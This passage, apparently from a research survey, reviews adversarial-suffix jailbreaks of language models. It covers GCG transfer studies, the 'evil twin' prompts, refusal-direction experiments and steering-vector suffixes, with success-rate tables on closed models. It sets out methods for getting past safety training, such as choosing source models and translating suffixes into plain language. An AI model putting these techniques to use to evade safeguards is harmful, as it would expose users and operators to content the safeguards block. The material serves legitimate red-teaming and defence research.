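The last step matters because some models answer many harmful requests without any attack. Suppose the streaming service's model reveals the ending for 30 of 100 films with the suffix and for 24 without it. The success rate with the suffix is 30%, but the suffix added only six percentage points.

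### The 2023 results

Researchers had found prompts that transferred between language models before 2023. Zou and colleagues report that earlier researchers had optimised a set of three-token prompts on GPT-2 to produce toxic text, and that about half of these also worked on davinci-002, a much larger OpenAI model. The new question was whether a suffix could get past safety training on a model that the suffix's makers had never had access to.

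Zou and colleagues ran GCG three times, using 25 requests. The first two runs used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and the third added two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. From each run they took the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps. They also joined the three suffixes end to end to make a fourth. The table shows the success rates on 388 other requests.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
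|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request for an affirmative opening | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

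The paper's overview gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, so readers may also meet those figures.

Nearly every suffix beat both baselines on every model except Claude 2, where the best result was about eight successes in 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface rejected some requests before the model read them. Success rates were close to 100% on several open models that weren't used to find the suffixes, but markedly lower on ChatGLM-6B.

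In the last row, each request gets up to four tries. The GPT and Claude models always picked the most likely token, so repeating the plain request would have produced the same reply. A fair baseline would have needed four different wordings of the request. On PaLM-2, the researchers sampled eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The 36.1% for one suffix could therefore correspond to a rate as low as 5% for a single reply.

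Using more source models or a longer suffix helped on some target models but not others. With Guanaco added to the source models, the success rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 but fell from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes together helped greatly on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the long string and replied with a request for clarification.

### Why a longer search can transfer worse

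During the run on four source models, the loss dropped steeply in the first half and then levelled off. Success on closed models also rose in the first half, but then began to fall while the loss was still decreasing slightly. Zou and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, with the suffix gaining features that work on many models early in the search and later swaps increasingly tailoring it to peculiarities of the source models.

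The suffix with the lowest loss may therefore not transfer best. A tester can save the suffix at intervals and choose between the saved versions by trying them on an open model that was not used in the search. The 2023 figures come from the lowest-loss suffixes, so a suffix from an earlier step might have done better.

### Whether Vicuna's training helped

The suffixes worked most often on GPT-3.5, and Zou and colleagues thought the choice of Vicuna as a source model might explain this. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs than between unrelated models. If this also holds for language models, the low success rates on Claude 2 partly reflect the lack of a similar copy of Claude, which makes them weaker evidence that Claude 2 was robust.

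The researchers suggested testing this by making such copies of Claude and GPT-4. They made a start by optimising suffixes on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, and these had the highest average success of the suffixes they compared. But the average covers a range of closed models, so it doesn't show that a copy of Claude is especially useful against Claude, which is what the hypothesis predicts.

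Training a model on another model's replies also doesn't pass on the other model's resistance to suffixes. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), revised as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy fine-tuned the base Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, on replies from the chat version. The copy refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as models with more elaborate safety training. After 100 steps of GCG, however, suffixes had raised the copy's rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points, while the chat model's rate had not changed. A tester who used the copy in place of the chat model would have found suffixes quickly but learned little about the chat model.

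### Transfer to a wider range of models

Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 search with three sets of source models: Vicuna-7B, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco. They optimised three suffixes on each set and tried them on 13 open models, some of which were also source models. For each suffix they reported the gain over the plain request and counted negative gains as zero.

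Six of the 13 models (two versions each of Llama-2, Gemma and Starling) had preference training for safety, using RLHF or DPO. On all six, the suffixes produced an average gain close to zero, whichever source models they came from. Transfer to the other seven, which had no such training, was inconsistent. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna alone worked to some extent on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, and suffixes from two of the three sets of source models had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat. OpenChat-3.5 resisted the suffixes despite having no such training.

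Two features of the test should have made transfer look better than it was: the researchers optimised and tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests, and they counted losses as zero, which can only raise an average. Their judge, Llama Guard, had the opposite effect, because it missed about half of real successes in tests by Chao and colleagues and by Boreiko and colleagues. That could halve a gain but is unlikely to hide one completely.

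The length of the search is a more serious concern. These searches averaged about 1,730 steps, more than three times as many as in 2023, and transfer had begun to fall well before step 500 in the earlier run. Meade and colleagues partly addressed this by reproducing the original set-up, with 500 steps, 388 new requests and scoring by refusal phrases. They got similar results to the 2023 study on Guanaco, MPT and Vicuna, and found no transfer to Llama-2-7B. Long searches therefore can't explain the failure on Llama-2. The reproduction did not include Gemma or Starling, so it is still unclear whether search length affected the results for those models.

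The team also optimised suffixes directly on the preference-trained models. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B didn't work on Llama-2-13B, or vice versa, even though the two models belong to the same family. But many of these suffixes barely worked even on the model they were optimised on. On Llama-2-13B, the average gain was only four percentage points, so we can infer little about transfer from those suffixes' failure on other models.

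Suffixes transferred to new requests much more easily than to new models. A suffix that worked on a model without preference training usually also worked on that model with requests from other benchmarks, including requests involving kinds of harm that the search had not covered.

### Does preference training explain the difference?

Meade and colleagues compared preference-trained models with models that were only fine-tuned on examples of good replies. The fine-tuned models often refused harmful requests without a suffix, but GCG found suffixes for them faster than for the preference-trained models, and suffixes from other models worked on them more often. The researchers tried 21 sets of source models. Suffixes from even the best sets almost never worked on Llama-2-7B or one version of Starling, but those from some sets often worked on Koala and on a Llama model fine-tuned on a few hundred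 safety examples.

The one controlled comparison doesn't support preference training as the cause. The team trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, once by fine-tuning and once with DPO, and GCG broke both versions about equally fast and equally often. They suggest that the model or the data set may have been too small for DPO to work properly. GPT-3.5 is another exception, since it had preference training and the team still reproduced the transfer to it. They found little transfer to GPT-4.

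Llama-2, Gemma and Starling differ from the other models in much more than one training step. Some of their developers had people attack the models at length and then improved the models in response. Resistance to transferred suffixes varied greatly among models that all refused plain requests, but the results don't establish which part of the training produced that resistance.

### Whether the two studies conflict

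The measurements are compatible. Zou and colleagues asked whether a tester with a few suffixes could get past a model's refusals, so they reported the success rate of the better of two suffixes, or counted a request as a success if any of four worked. Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes to estimate the result of a typical run. If three suffixes succeed on 60%, 0% and 0% of requests, the first method gives 60% and the second gives 20%.

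The choice of models accounts for most of the remaining difference. According to Meade and colleagues, the 2023 paper listed Llama-2-Chat among its transfer targets but gave no transfer figure for it. They attribute their different conclusion to the wider range of models they tested, and they don't rule out that a suffix could transfer to a preference-trained model.

The studies do conflict over how far to generalise. "Universal and transferable" was too strong a description of suffixes that worked on some models and failed on others. The title of the 2024 version was arguably too strong in the other direction, and the 2025 version claims only that suffixes don't transfer consistently. A suffix that works on a closed model shows that the model is vulnerable, but one that fails is weak evidence of safety, because another run of the same search might have produced a suffix that worked.

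### Using a transferred suffix as a starting point

Some later methods improved the frozen suffix, as Xiao and colleagues did with several short starts.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, continue optimising the suffix on a second model instead of freezing it. Their method, DeGCG, first searches on one model for a suffix that produces only the first word of compliance, such as "Sure". This first token is the hardest part of the usual target text to reach, and it is the same for every request. The search then continues from that suffix on the second model, using the full affirmative opening as the target text. This requires the second model's weights, so it can't be used on a closed model, but it shows whether anything useful carries over from the first.

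On Llama-2-7B, ordinary GCG succeeded on 19.5% of held-out requests. Running the first stage on Starling, Mistral or OpenChat raised success to 29.6%, 28.9% and 25.2% respectively, with the same total of 500 steps. Running both stages on Llama-2 raised it to 39.0%. Searching for the first word separately therefore helps even without a change of model, and running the first stage on another model keeps part of that benefit. On Mistral, ordinary GCG already reached 84.4%, which left little room for improvement, and running the first stage on other models gave between 78.6% and 86.8%.

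Liu and colleagues also report a 74.5% success rate on Starling for a baseline that optimises suffixes on several models and applies them directly. Meade and colleagues found near-zero gains on the same family. These results may disagree less than they seem to, because the 74.5% includes any requests that Starling would have answered without a suffix, and the two studies used different suffixes and judges.

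### Natural prompts from an investigator model

Li and colleagues tested natural prompts the same way. They trained an investigator against Llama-3.1 8B, then tried its prompts on larger and closed models. For harmful requests, they used the same set-up as on the source model, with 50 requests, the best of 25 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge.

The investigator had first learned to write prompts from WildChat, a collection of messages from real users that may include attacks. To test how much this mattered, Li and colleagues trained a second investigator that started from UltraChat, a collection written entirely by models.

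| Target model | Exact harmful strings, WildChat | Harmful requests, WildChat | Harmful requests, UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (source) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in the system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in the user's message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

Both investigators succeeded on every request to the source model, and both did well on a Llama model almost nine times its size. Changing the data made a large difference only on the closed models. This suggests that training against one Llama model exposed weaknesses that the other shared, while most of the success on GPT-4o and Claude came from techniques that people had already worked out. Before its reinforcement learning, the first investigator even wrote a prompt for Llama that addressed the model as "chatgpt4".

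The second part of this explanation is less certain than the first. Real users' messages are also more varied than synthetic ones, which could make an investigator better at writing prompts even if none of those messages were attacks. The numbers are also small, so the fall from eight requests to four with the prompt in the user's message could be chance, although the falls from 14 and 13 to none are too large to be.

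The results for closed models also lack a plain-request baseline. *Deciphering the Chaos* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o complied with 11% of requests that had no attack, though it used a different set of requests and a different judge. Some of the 16% in the table might therefore have occurred without the investigator.

### Evidence from 2026

Jeong and colleagues tested the transfer of adversarial tokens spread over the gaps in a request. They optimised one set of tokens and positions on Vicuna-7B with 50 requests, then froze both. Since requests differ in length, they scaled the positions, so a token placed halfway through the longest training request goes halfway through every other request.

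They tried the result on the 388 requests from 2023, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro as targets. They describe the success rates as comparable to or higher than those of GCG's universal suffixes. Suffix-style transfer from a small 2023 model therefore still occurs, but the newest target came out in 2025. The comparison with GCG alone also doesn't show how much the success rate improved over the plain request.

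Matt Fredrikson, who helped develop GCG and now runs the AI security company Gray Swan AI, discussed the subject in a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. The episode's summary mentions jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It doesn't name the systems, give a date or success rate, or say whether the prompts were readable, so the remark may refer to the 2023 work. The summary is not enough to conclude that such prompts work on the leading models of late 2026, though nothing in these studies shows that they fail.

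### Readable and unreadable prompts under equal conditions

The investigator's 28% on GPT-4o and the suffixes' 46.9% on GPT-4 don't show which kind of prompt transfers better, because the models, requests, judges and numbers of tries all differ. *Deciphering the Chaos* comes closest to an equal comparison. It tested several attacks on seven closed models with 200 HarmBench requests, HarmBench's judge and at most ten queries per request.

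An improved version of GCG, run on Llama-3.1 8B, generated ten suffixes for each request. Llama-3.1 8B also wrote the prompts for PAP, PAIR and TAP. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several revisions in parallel and drops the weaker ones.

The study's own method translates suffixes into plain language. A model generates possible meanings for a suffix's fragments, then writes a fluent prompt that gives the same instructions. For example, if a suffix contained word fragments about rhyme and short lines, the translated prompt for the streaming service's model might be "Name the murderer in a short poem."

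| Target model | Plain request | Suffixes | PAP | PAIR | TAP | Translated suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.5% | 91.5% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 50.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4 | 7.0% | 30.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% | 46.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.5% | 25.5% | 24.5% | 22.5% | 39.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.0% | 27.5% | 38.0% | 31.5% | 52.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 40.5% | 47.0% | 41.0% | 61.0% | 87.5% |
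| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 58.0% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 38.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.0% | 25.5% | 4.5% | 15.5% | 39.0% | 57.5% |
| Average | 9.6% | 42.6% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 46.5% | 81.8% |

Readability alone gave no clear advantage. On average, the suffixes did better than PAP and PAIR and slightly worse than TAP, although PAIR and TAP, unlike the suffix method, could revise their prompts using the target's replies. GPT-3.5 accounts for much of the suffixes' average. Without it, the suffixes succeeded on 34.5% of requests and TAP on 45.9%.

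Only the suffixes and their translations test whether something found on one model works on another, and the readable translations did much better. The 81.8% includes the effect of adding a second suffix and rewording each request before translation. Without those additions, the average was 61.8%, still 19 percentage points above the untranslated suffixes.

Part of that gap comes from selection. The researchers translated the suffix that had done best out of five on GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the test models. On that model, the translations of the five suffixes succeeded on between 42.5% and 65.5% of requests. Even the least successful translation did better than ten untranslated suffixes together, which succeeded on 27.5%.

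It is harder to say how much of the success came from the suffix, because the translating model knew that its task was to write a jailbreak, and the study did not have it write ten prompts without seeing a suffix. The translator's skill clearly mattered, since prompts from Vicuna-13B worked on 46.5% of requests to GPT-4o mini when Llama-3.1 8B translated them and 29.5% when Vicuna did. The source of the suffix mattered too. When Llama-3.1 8B was the translator, the average success rate was 32.4% with suffixes from Llama-2-7B and 53.9% with suffixes from Llama-3.1 8B itself.

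Other fluent prompts have transferred badly. Meade and colleagues optimised AutoDAN's readable prompts on Vicuna and found that, like GCG's suffixes, they transferred poorly to the preference-trained models. In *Deciphering the Chaos*, a human-written template worked on 92.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 but on none to Claude 3 Haiku.

On this evidence, putting an attack into plain language helps it transfer if its instructions also work on the target model, probably because another model can follow a sentence more reliably than fragments. Readability alone isn't enough. The finding rests mainly on one study of models from 2023 and 2024, which used the same benchmark for both its suffix-training requests and its test requests.

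Researchers could run a stronger test by optimising suffixes and training an investigator on the same source models, then freezing ten prompts of each kind for every request. They would try these prompts and ten rewordings of the plain request on current models, using new requests and a single judge.

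## Finding out why an unreadable suffix works

In *Deciphering the Chaos*, Li and colleagues translated suffixes into plain language, and the translations worked on closed models more often than the originals. This suggests that a suffix can contain instructions a person might have written, but researchers have proposed other explanations. The table lists four, with a prediction and a test for each.

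| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: the string is so unlike the training data that safety training doesn't cover it | Other strange strings work about as well | Swap tokens for unrelated ones |
| Meaning: the model picks up instructions or topics from the fragments | Related words can replace each other, and a readable version has a similar effect | Replace single tokens, or translate the suffix |
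| Response format: the suffix makes the model reply in a set form, such as a list, which leaves no place for a refusal | Replies to harmless requests take the same form | Add the suffix to harmless requests |
| Refusal signal: the suffix weakens an internal pattern that normally leads to a refusal | Weakening the pattern directly has the same effect | Measure the pattern with and without the suffix, then change it directly |

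Several of these explanations can apply to the same suffix. If a suffix makes the streaming service's model reveal the murderer, fragments of it might act as a request for numbered plot points. The numbered format might then make the model unlikely to begin with a refusal, and the refusal signal might be weak as a result.

### Input that safety training doesn't cover

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find gibberish prompts that made chat models produce chosen texts, testing 800 texts on four models. Short texts and texts resembling the training data, such as passages from Wikipedia, were easier to elicit. Harmful texts were no harder than harmless ones. The researchers took this as a sign that safety training doesn't extend to such unusual input.

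Noise could therefore explain why the model doesn't refuse, but not why it produces one text rather than another. Changing a single token could also spoil the gibberish's effect. The altered string is just as strange as the original, so it should have worked too if strangeness were enough.

### Evil twins of ordinary prompts

A successful suffix stops the model from refusing and also influences what it writes instead. Researchers can study the second effect separately by using harmless prompts, which the model has no reason to refuse.

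Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started with ordinary prompts, such as "Describe the star formation process." They sampled 100 replies to each one from Vicuna-7B, then used GCG to find a string that made those same replies as likely as possible. They call such a string an *evil twin*, because it is unreadable but has nearly the same effect as the original. For an original prompt p* and a twin p, they measured the difference in effect as

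d = average of [log P(reply | p*) − log P(reply | p)],

where the average runs over replies to the original. It is zero if both prompts give every reply the same probability.

The twin of the star prompt had a distance of 4.4, so a typical reply was about 80 times less likely after the twin than after the original. The researchers also showed GPT-4 the 100 replies and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. Its answer, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a distance of 16.3, or a factor of about 12 million. Some of that gap may be due to the change from an instruction to a question, which could affect how a reply begins.

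Across 100 prompts, GCG came closer to the original than GPT-4 did in 54% of cases when GCG started from arbitrary tokens, and in 92% when it started from GPT-4's suggestion. Relevant words in a twin, such as "stars", may therefore be left over from the starting text, so their presence alone is weak evidence that the twin wouldn't work without them.

### Keywords, fillers and the last token

Many twins look like a few relevant words surrounded by junk. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing each of the first six tokens in turn with a placeholder for an unknown token. The replacements generally changed the output more for twins than for the original prompts, which means that much of the apparent junk affected the output.

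Shuffling the tokens showed that, on the Pythia models, which have no chat training, nearly all the twins were less sensitive to word order than the originals. On Mistral, most twins were more sensitive, and on Vicuna there was no clear difference.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tried many more replacements in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They used GCG to search for ten-token strings that would make Pythia-6.9B write a given continuation exactly, and kept the 208 that did. Before trying replacements, they deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens. The unneeded tokens are probably there because GCG has to fill a fixed number of positions.

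The researchers then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The median number of substitutes was 15 and the mean 303, because the tokens behaved in two different ways:

- Keywords had few substitutes, and these were usually related in meaning. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland".
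- Fillers had many substitutes with no common meaning, but deleting a filler changed the continuation.

The last token almost never had a substitute. It often formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation, as in ordinary text. A test that replaces each token with the same placeholder can't show which other tokens would have worked. This helps to explain why nearly every token seemed to matter in the evil-twins study.

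Some replacements changed the output in a way that made sense. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. The meaning explanation predicts this, but the tendency was weak overall. About 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In 59% of these cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one, compared with 48% for the original token.

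Shuffling the tokens also destroyed almost all of the effect, even when the last token stayed in place, so the strings are more than lists of keywords. Shuffling may do this partly because it separates the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split.

Only one of the six models in this study, OLMo-7B-Instruct, had chat training. On that model, deletion shortened only 27% of the strings, so GCG may leave fewer useless tokens when it attacks a chat model. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* reaches a similar conclusion, that models filter out noise and infer meaning from the words that remain.

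### Different activity, similar dependence

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. *Attention* is the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, weighting some more than others.

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared machine-made prompts with prompts written by people. Even when the outputs were similar, the two kinds of prompt produced different patterns of attention and activated different units. The researchers suggest, on preliminary evidence, that only natural language engages the parts of the model that specialise in language.

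Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, tested whether such differences affect the output. They made evil twins for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. Using a few activations at the last token, a simple classifier could tell the twins from the original prompts with high accuracy, but it did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from randomly generated ones. The classifier was therefore detecting more than strangeness in the twins, which counts against the noise explanation.

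The researchers then set the activations that best distinguished twins from natural prompts to zero and checked how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. At most layers, this changed the predictions about as much for natural prompts as for twins, so the model does not depend on these activations more for twins than for natural prompts.

Each layer's activations can be converted into a prediction of the next token. In chat models, these predictions were similar for a twin and its original in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. The model can evidently reach the same prediction through different intermediate computations.

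In both models whose training text the researchers could check, the twins also contained rarer tokens than the original prompts. The researchers suggest that a model learns less about rare tokens, and that this may give the search a stronger signal. If so, suffixes would look strange partly because of how GCG chooses tokens. But when the researchers removed tokens one at a time, the most influential ones were usually nouns and punctuation marks, as in natural prompts.

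### Instructions in the fragments

The evil-twin studies show how gibberish can control harmless text, but explaining an attack also requires studying suffixes that prevent a refusal. In *Deciphering the Chaos*, Li and colleagues give examples in which the reply to a harmful request has a tone, format or side topic that matches recognisable words in the suffix. They suggest that the side topic may draw the model's attention away from the harmful request.

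These examples show that the model used some of the words, but not that those words prevented the refusal, because the researchers selected the examples and the words could have affected only the style. Deleting the words and checking whether the refusal returned would separate the two effects. The success of the translations is stronger evidence that the suffix works through its meaning, although a skilled translating model can also add its own persuasive ideas.

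### Response format as the cause

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested whether a suffix trained only on harmless text could weaken refusals. They took 1,000 harmless questions and had a model answer them either as poems or as structured points. For each form, they optimised one suffix that made a chat model answer in that form. They then added the suffix to 500 other harmless questions and 520 harmful requests.

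| Target model | Form of reply | Harmless questions answered in that form | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Poem | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| | Structured points | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Poem | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| | Structured points | 88.6% | 88.3% |

Llama-2 is the more informative model because it answered none of the harmful requests without a suffix. Mistral has weaker safety training and may have answered many of them anyway. On Llama-2, both suffixes controlled the form of harmless replies equally well, but only the suffix for structured points weakened refusals. Controlling the form of replies is therefore not enough to weaken refusals, and it matters which form the suffix produces.

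One possible reason is that a list usually begins with a number or a heading, which replaces the opening words of a refusal. The suffix would then act much like a response prefix. A poem can begin in many ways, including with a refusal in verse. The experiment doesn't test this, but a tester could by measuring the probability of a list's first token after each suffix.

Zhao and colleagues also took suffixes optimised on harmful requests and answers and added them to harmless questions. One such suffix succeeded on 77.8% of harmful requests to Llama-2 and produced bullet points in 78.4% of replies to harmless questions. Another succeeded on 93.5% of harmful requests but made only 23.8% of harmless replies read like stories, so a story format can hardly explain most of its success. The researchers acknowledge that some suffixes had no visible effect on style. The bullet points may also just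 reflect the format of the answers on which the suffix was optimised.

### Whether the suffix outweighs the request

To compare the influence of the suffix and the request, Zhao and colleagues recorded the final layer's activations just before the reply for the request alone, the suffix alone and the two together. They then calculated how strongly the activations for the two together correlated with those for each alone. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns match apart from scale, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

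| Suffix | Correlation with request alone | Correlation with suffix alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| GCG suffix for one request | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Poem | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Structured points | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Optimised on harmful answers, replies resemble BASIC code | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The last three suffixes are sequences of embeddings that needn't correspond to any tokens, so nobody could type them. The GCG suffix consists of real tokens, and it also outweighed the request. The poem suffix did not outweigh the request, and it rarely prevented a refusal.

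This pattern fits the idea that a suffix works by dominating the model's response. But the final layer's activations largely determine the next token. If the model is about to begin with "1." whether or not the request is included, the activations will be similar for that reason alone. The correlation may therefore show that the suffix succeeded but not how.

Measurements of attention don't settle the question either, because the results of Jeong and colleagues and those of Eddoubi and colleagues support different answers.

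### The refusal signal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages is a list of numbers that defines a direction, d. For activations h, the strength of the refusal signal is

r = (h · d) / ‖d‖,

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. In a toy model with two activations, let d be (3, 4), which has length 5. If h is (10, 5), then r is (30 + 20) / 5 = 10. If a suffix changes h to (2, −1), r falls to 0.4. Real models have thousands of activations per token at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

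Arditi and colleagues found that open chat models largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed this signal at every layer. Adding the signal while the models processed harmless prompts made them refuse even to list the benefits of yoga. The signal therefore helps cause refusals and is not just a by-product of them.

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, used the refusal signal to test whether a suffix could have the same effect. They ran GCG on Llama-2-7B for 200 steps to reduce this signal, rather than to make an affirmative opening more likely. One version measured the signal at a single layer and token, and another at all layers and tokens. The table compares the resulting universal suffixes on new harmful requests.

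| Method | Replies without a refusal phrase | Successes according to HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% |
| Suffix against the signal at one layer and token | 84% | 4% |
| Suffix against the signal everywhere | 91% | 1% |
| Removing the signal inside the model | 98% | 62% |

The suffixes reduced the number of refusal phrases but rarely produced a harmful answer. Removing the signal directly reduced refusal phrases and also produced harmful answers. The suffixes may have weakened the signal too little, or changed other activations in ways that spoiled the answer.

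The searches may also have been too weak for a fair test. Ordinary GCG had no successes here, although Zou and colleagues' universal suffix, found with a longer search, had worked on most held-out requests to the same model. Cakar and colleagues suggest that the broader target did better because the model represents refusal across many layers, but they note that this target may simply have given the search more guidance. Whether the broader target produced more harmful answers depends on the judge. HarmBench's judge classified fewer replies as harmful with the broader target, but a version of Llama Guard classified 9% as harmful with the broader target and 6% with the narrower one.

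### Suffixes that reproduce a steering vector

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to produce a chosen behaviour. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, looked for suffixes with the same effect. Akar chose the suffix that brought the activations closest to those the vector would have produced, measured at the template tokens that separate the user's message from the reply.

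Akar's main test used a harmless behaviour, answering English questions in German. Akar built a vector for it from pairs of German and English texts. On Gemma-2-2B, the vector itself worked for 90% of 30 questions, and activation-matching suffixes, optimised separately for each question, worked for 86.7%. Ordinary GCG, which targeted a German opening sentence, worked for 36.7%. On Qwen3-1.7B, the activation-matching suffixes worked for 96.7% and ordinary GCG for 83.3%. Akar tried only one German opening, so another might have narrowed the gap.

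The results show that text can reproduce most of the effect of editing activations directly. These suffixes came from a search designed to match the vector, so the results don't establish that an ordinary GCG suffix works this way.

Akar also tested whether a readable version of a suffix kept its effect. A universal suffix for Gemma made the model answer 73.3% of new questions in German. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix halfway through the search, the finished suffix reached 96.7%. But the search kept changing tokens after the rewrite, so the finished suffix may not have been fully readable. Rewriting the suffix only after the search is a cleaner test of meaning. In that test, GPT-5.5's version worked 70% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B's never worked. A rewrite may therefore fail because of the rewriting model's limits rather than because the suffix lacks meaning.

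The final distance to the vector's activations was about the same with and without the halfway rewrite, but the success rates differed. Matching those activations closely therefore does not fully explain the behaviour, even in this simple task.

Results for refusal were weaker. Akar reversed the refusal vector and tested it on 22 harmful requests, scoring the responses with HarmBench's judge and a check for refusal phrases.

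| Target model | Method | No refusal phrase | HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Reversed vector, no suffix | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| | Suffix matching the vector | 90.9% | 27.3% |
| | Ordinary GCG | 36.4% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Suffix matching the vector | 90.9% | 40.9% |
| | Ordinary GCG | 100% | 50.0% |

By the judge's count, the two kinds of suffix differ by three requests on Gemma and two on Qwen, so neither ranking is reliable. The gap between the two scoring rules is much larger. As in Cakar and colleagues' experiment, a suffix aimed at the refusal signal often prevented the usual refusal phrases without producing a harmful answer. Weakening the signal may be part of how a suffix works, but for an attack to succeed, the model must also stay on the request and answer it.

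### Whether natural prompts use the same mechanisms

Three of these studies compare machine-made and natural prompts directly. Kervadec and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt produce different patterns of attention and activation. In the 2025 evil-twins study, Melamed and colleagues also found distinctive activations, but zeroing them disrupted both kinds of prompt to a similar extent. These results are compatible, because two prompts can produce different activity and still depend on many of the same mechanisms.

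Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated their deletion and replacement tests on the natural text that had led to the same continuations. They could shorten more than 99% of these passages, removing an average of 24 of their 39 tokens. They removed more tokens than from the ten-token strings partly because the passages were longer, but 95% of the passages also lost at least one of their last ten tokens. The last token was again the hardest to change, and the rest included both keywords and fillers. The features that make machine-made strings look alien to people therefore also appear in how models process ordinary text.

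All three comparisons used prompts that the model had no reason to refuse, so they provide little evidence about whether readable jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes prevent refusals in the same way. Readable jailbreaks can also change how a request appears, for example by presenting it as fiction or claiming permission. The refusal signal might then be weak because the model has classified the request as acceptable, whereas a suffix might weaken the signal without changing that classification.

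Researchers could separate these cases with the streaming service's model. They would measure its refusal signal when it declines to name the murderer, then add either a suffix or a readable scenario that makes it answer. If the signal falls with both prompts, they could restore it to its original strength and see whether the refusal returns. They could also add a random string of the same length to measure how much of the change comes from extra text alone. If restoring the signal brought back refusals for suffixes but not for scenarios, the two kinds of prompt would be exploiting different weaknesses.

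Why a suffix works also matters for defences. Melamed and colleagues suggest training a classifier on a model's activations to flag optimised prompts before the model replies. They trained theirs on harmless twins and small models, so its accuracy on real attacks is uncertain. A classifier that learns to separate optimised strings from natural language would also probably miss a readable jailbreak, even if both affected refusal in similar ways.

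## Judging what an elicited output says about the model

Suppose a tester finds a suffix that makes the streaming service's model reply "The gardener is the murderer." The suffix proves that some input produces this sentence, but not that the model tends to reveal endings, or even that it has information about this one. The same search effort might have produced "The butler is the murderer", in which case the name would reflect the tester's choice of target, not information the model had.

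The objection from expressiveness is that if a search can make a model produce almost any output, eliciting a particular one reveals little about the model. How serious this is depends on how much information the input can carry and how much of the output the tester specified.

### Whether random networks can state facts

People who raise the objection often add that optimised prompts can extract facts even from an untrained network with random weights. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of research on models' factual knowledge, repeats this claim about prompts found in "discrete or continuous spaces" without separating the two. One of its two sources for the claim, *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021), reports sharply different results for the two kinds of prompt.

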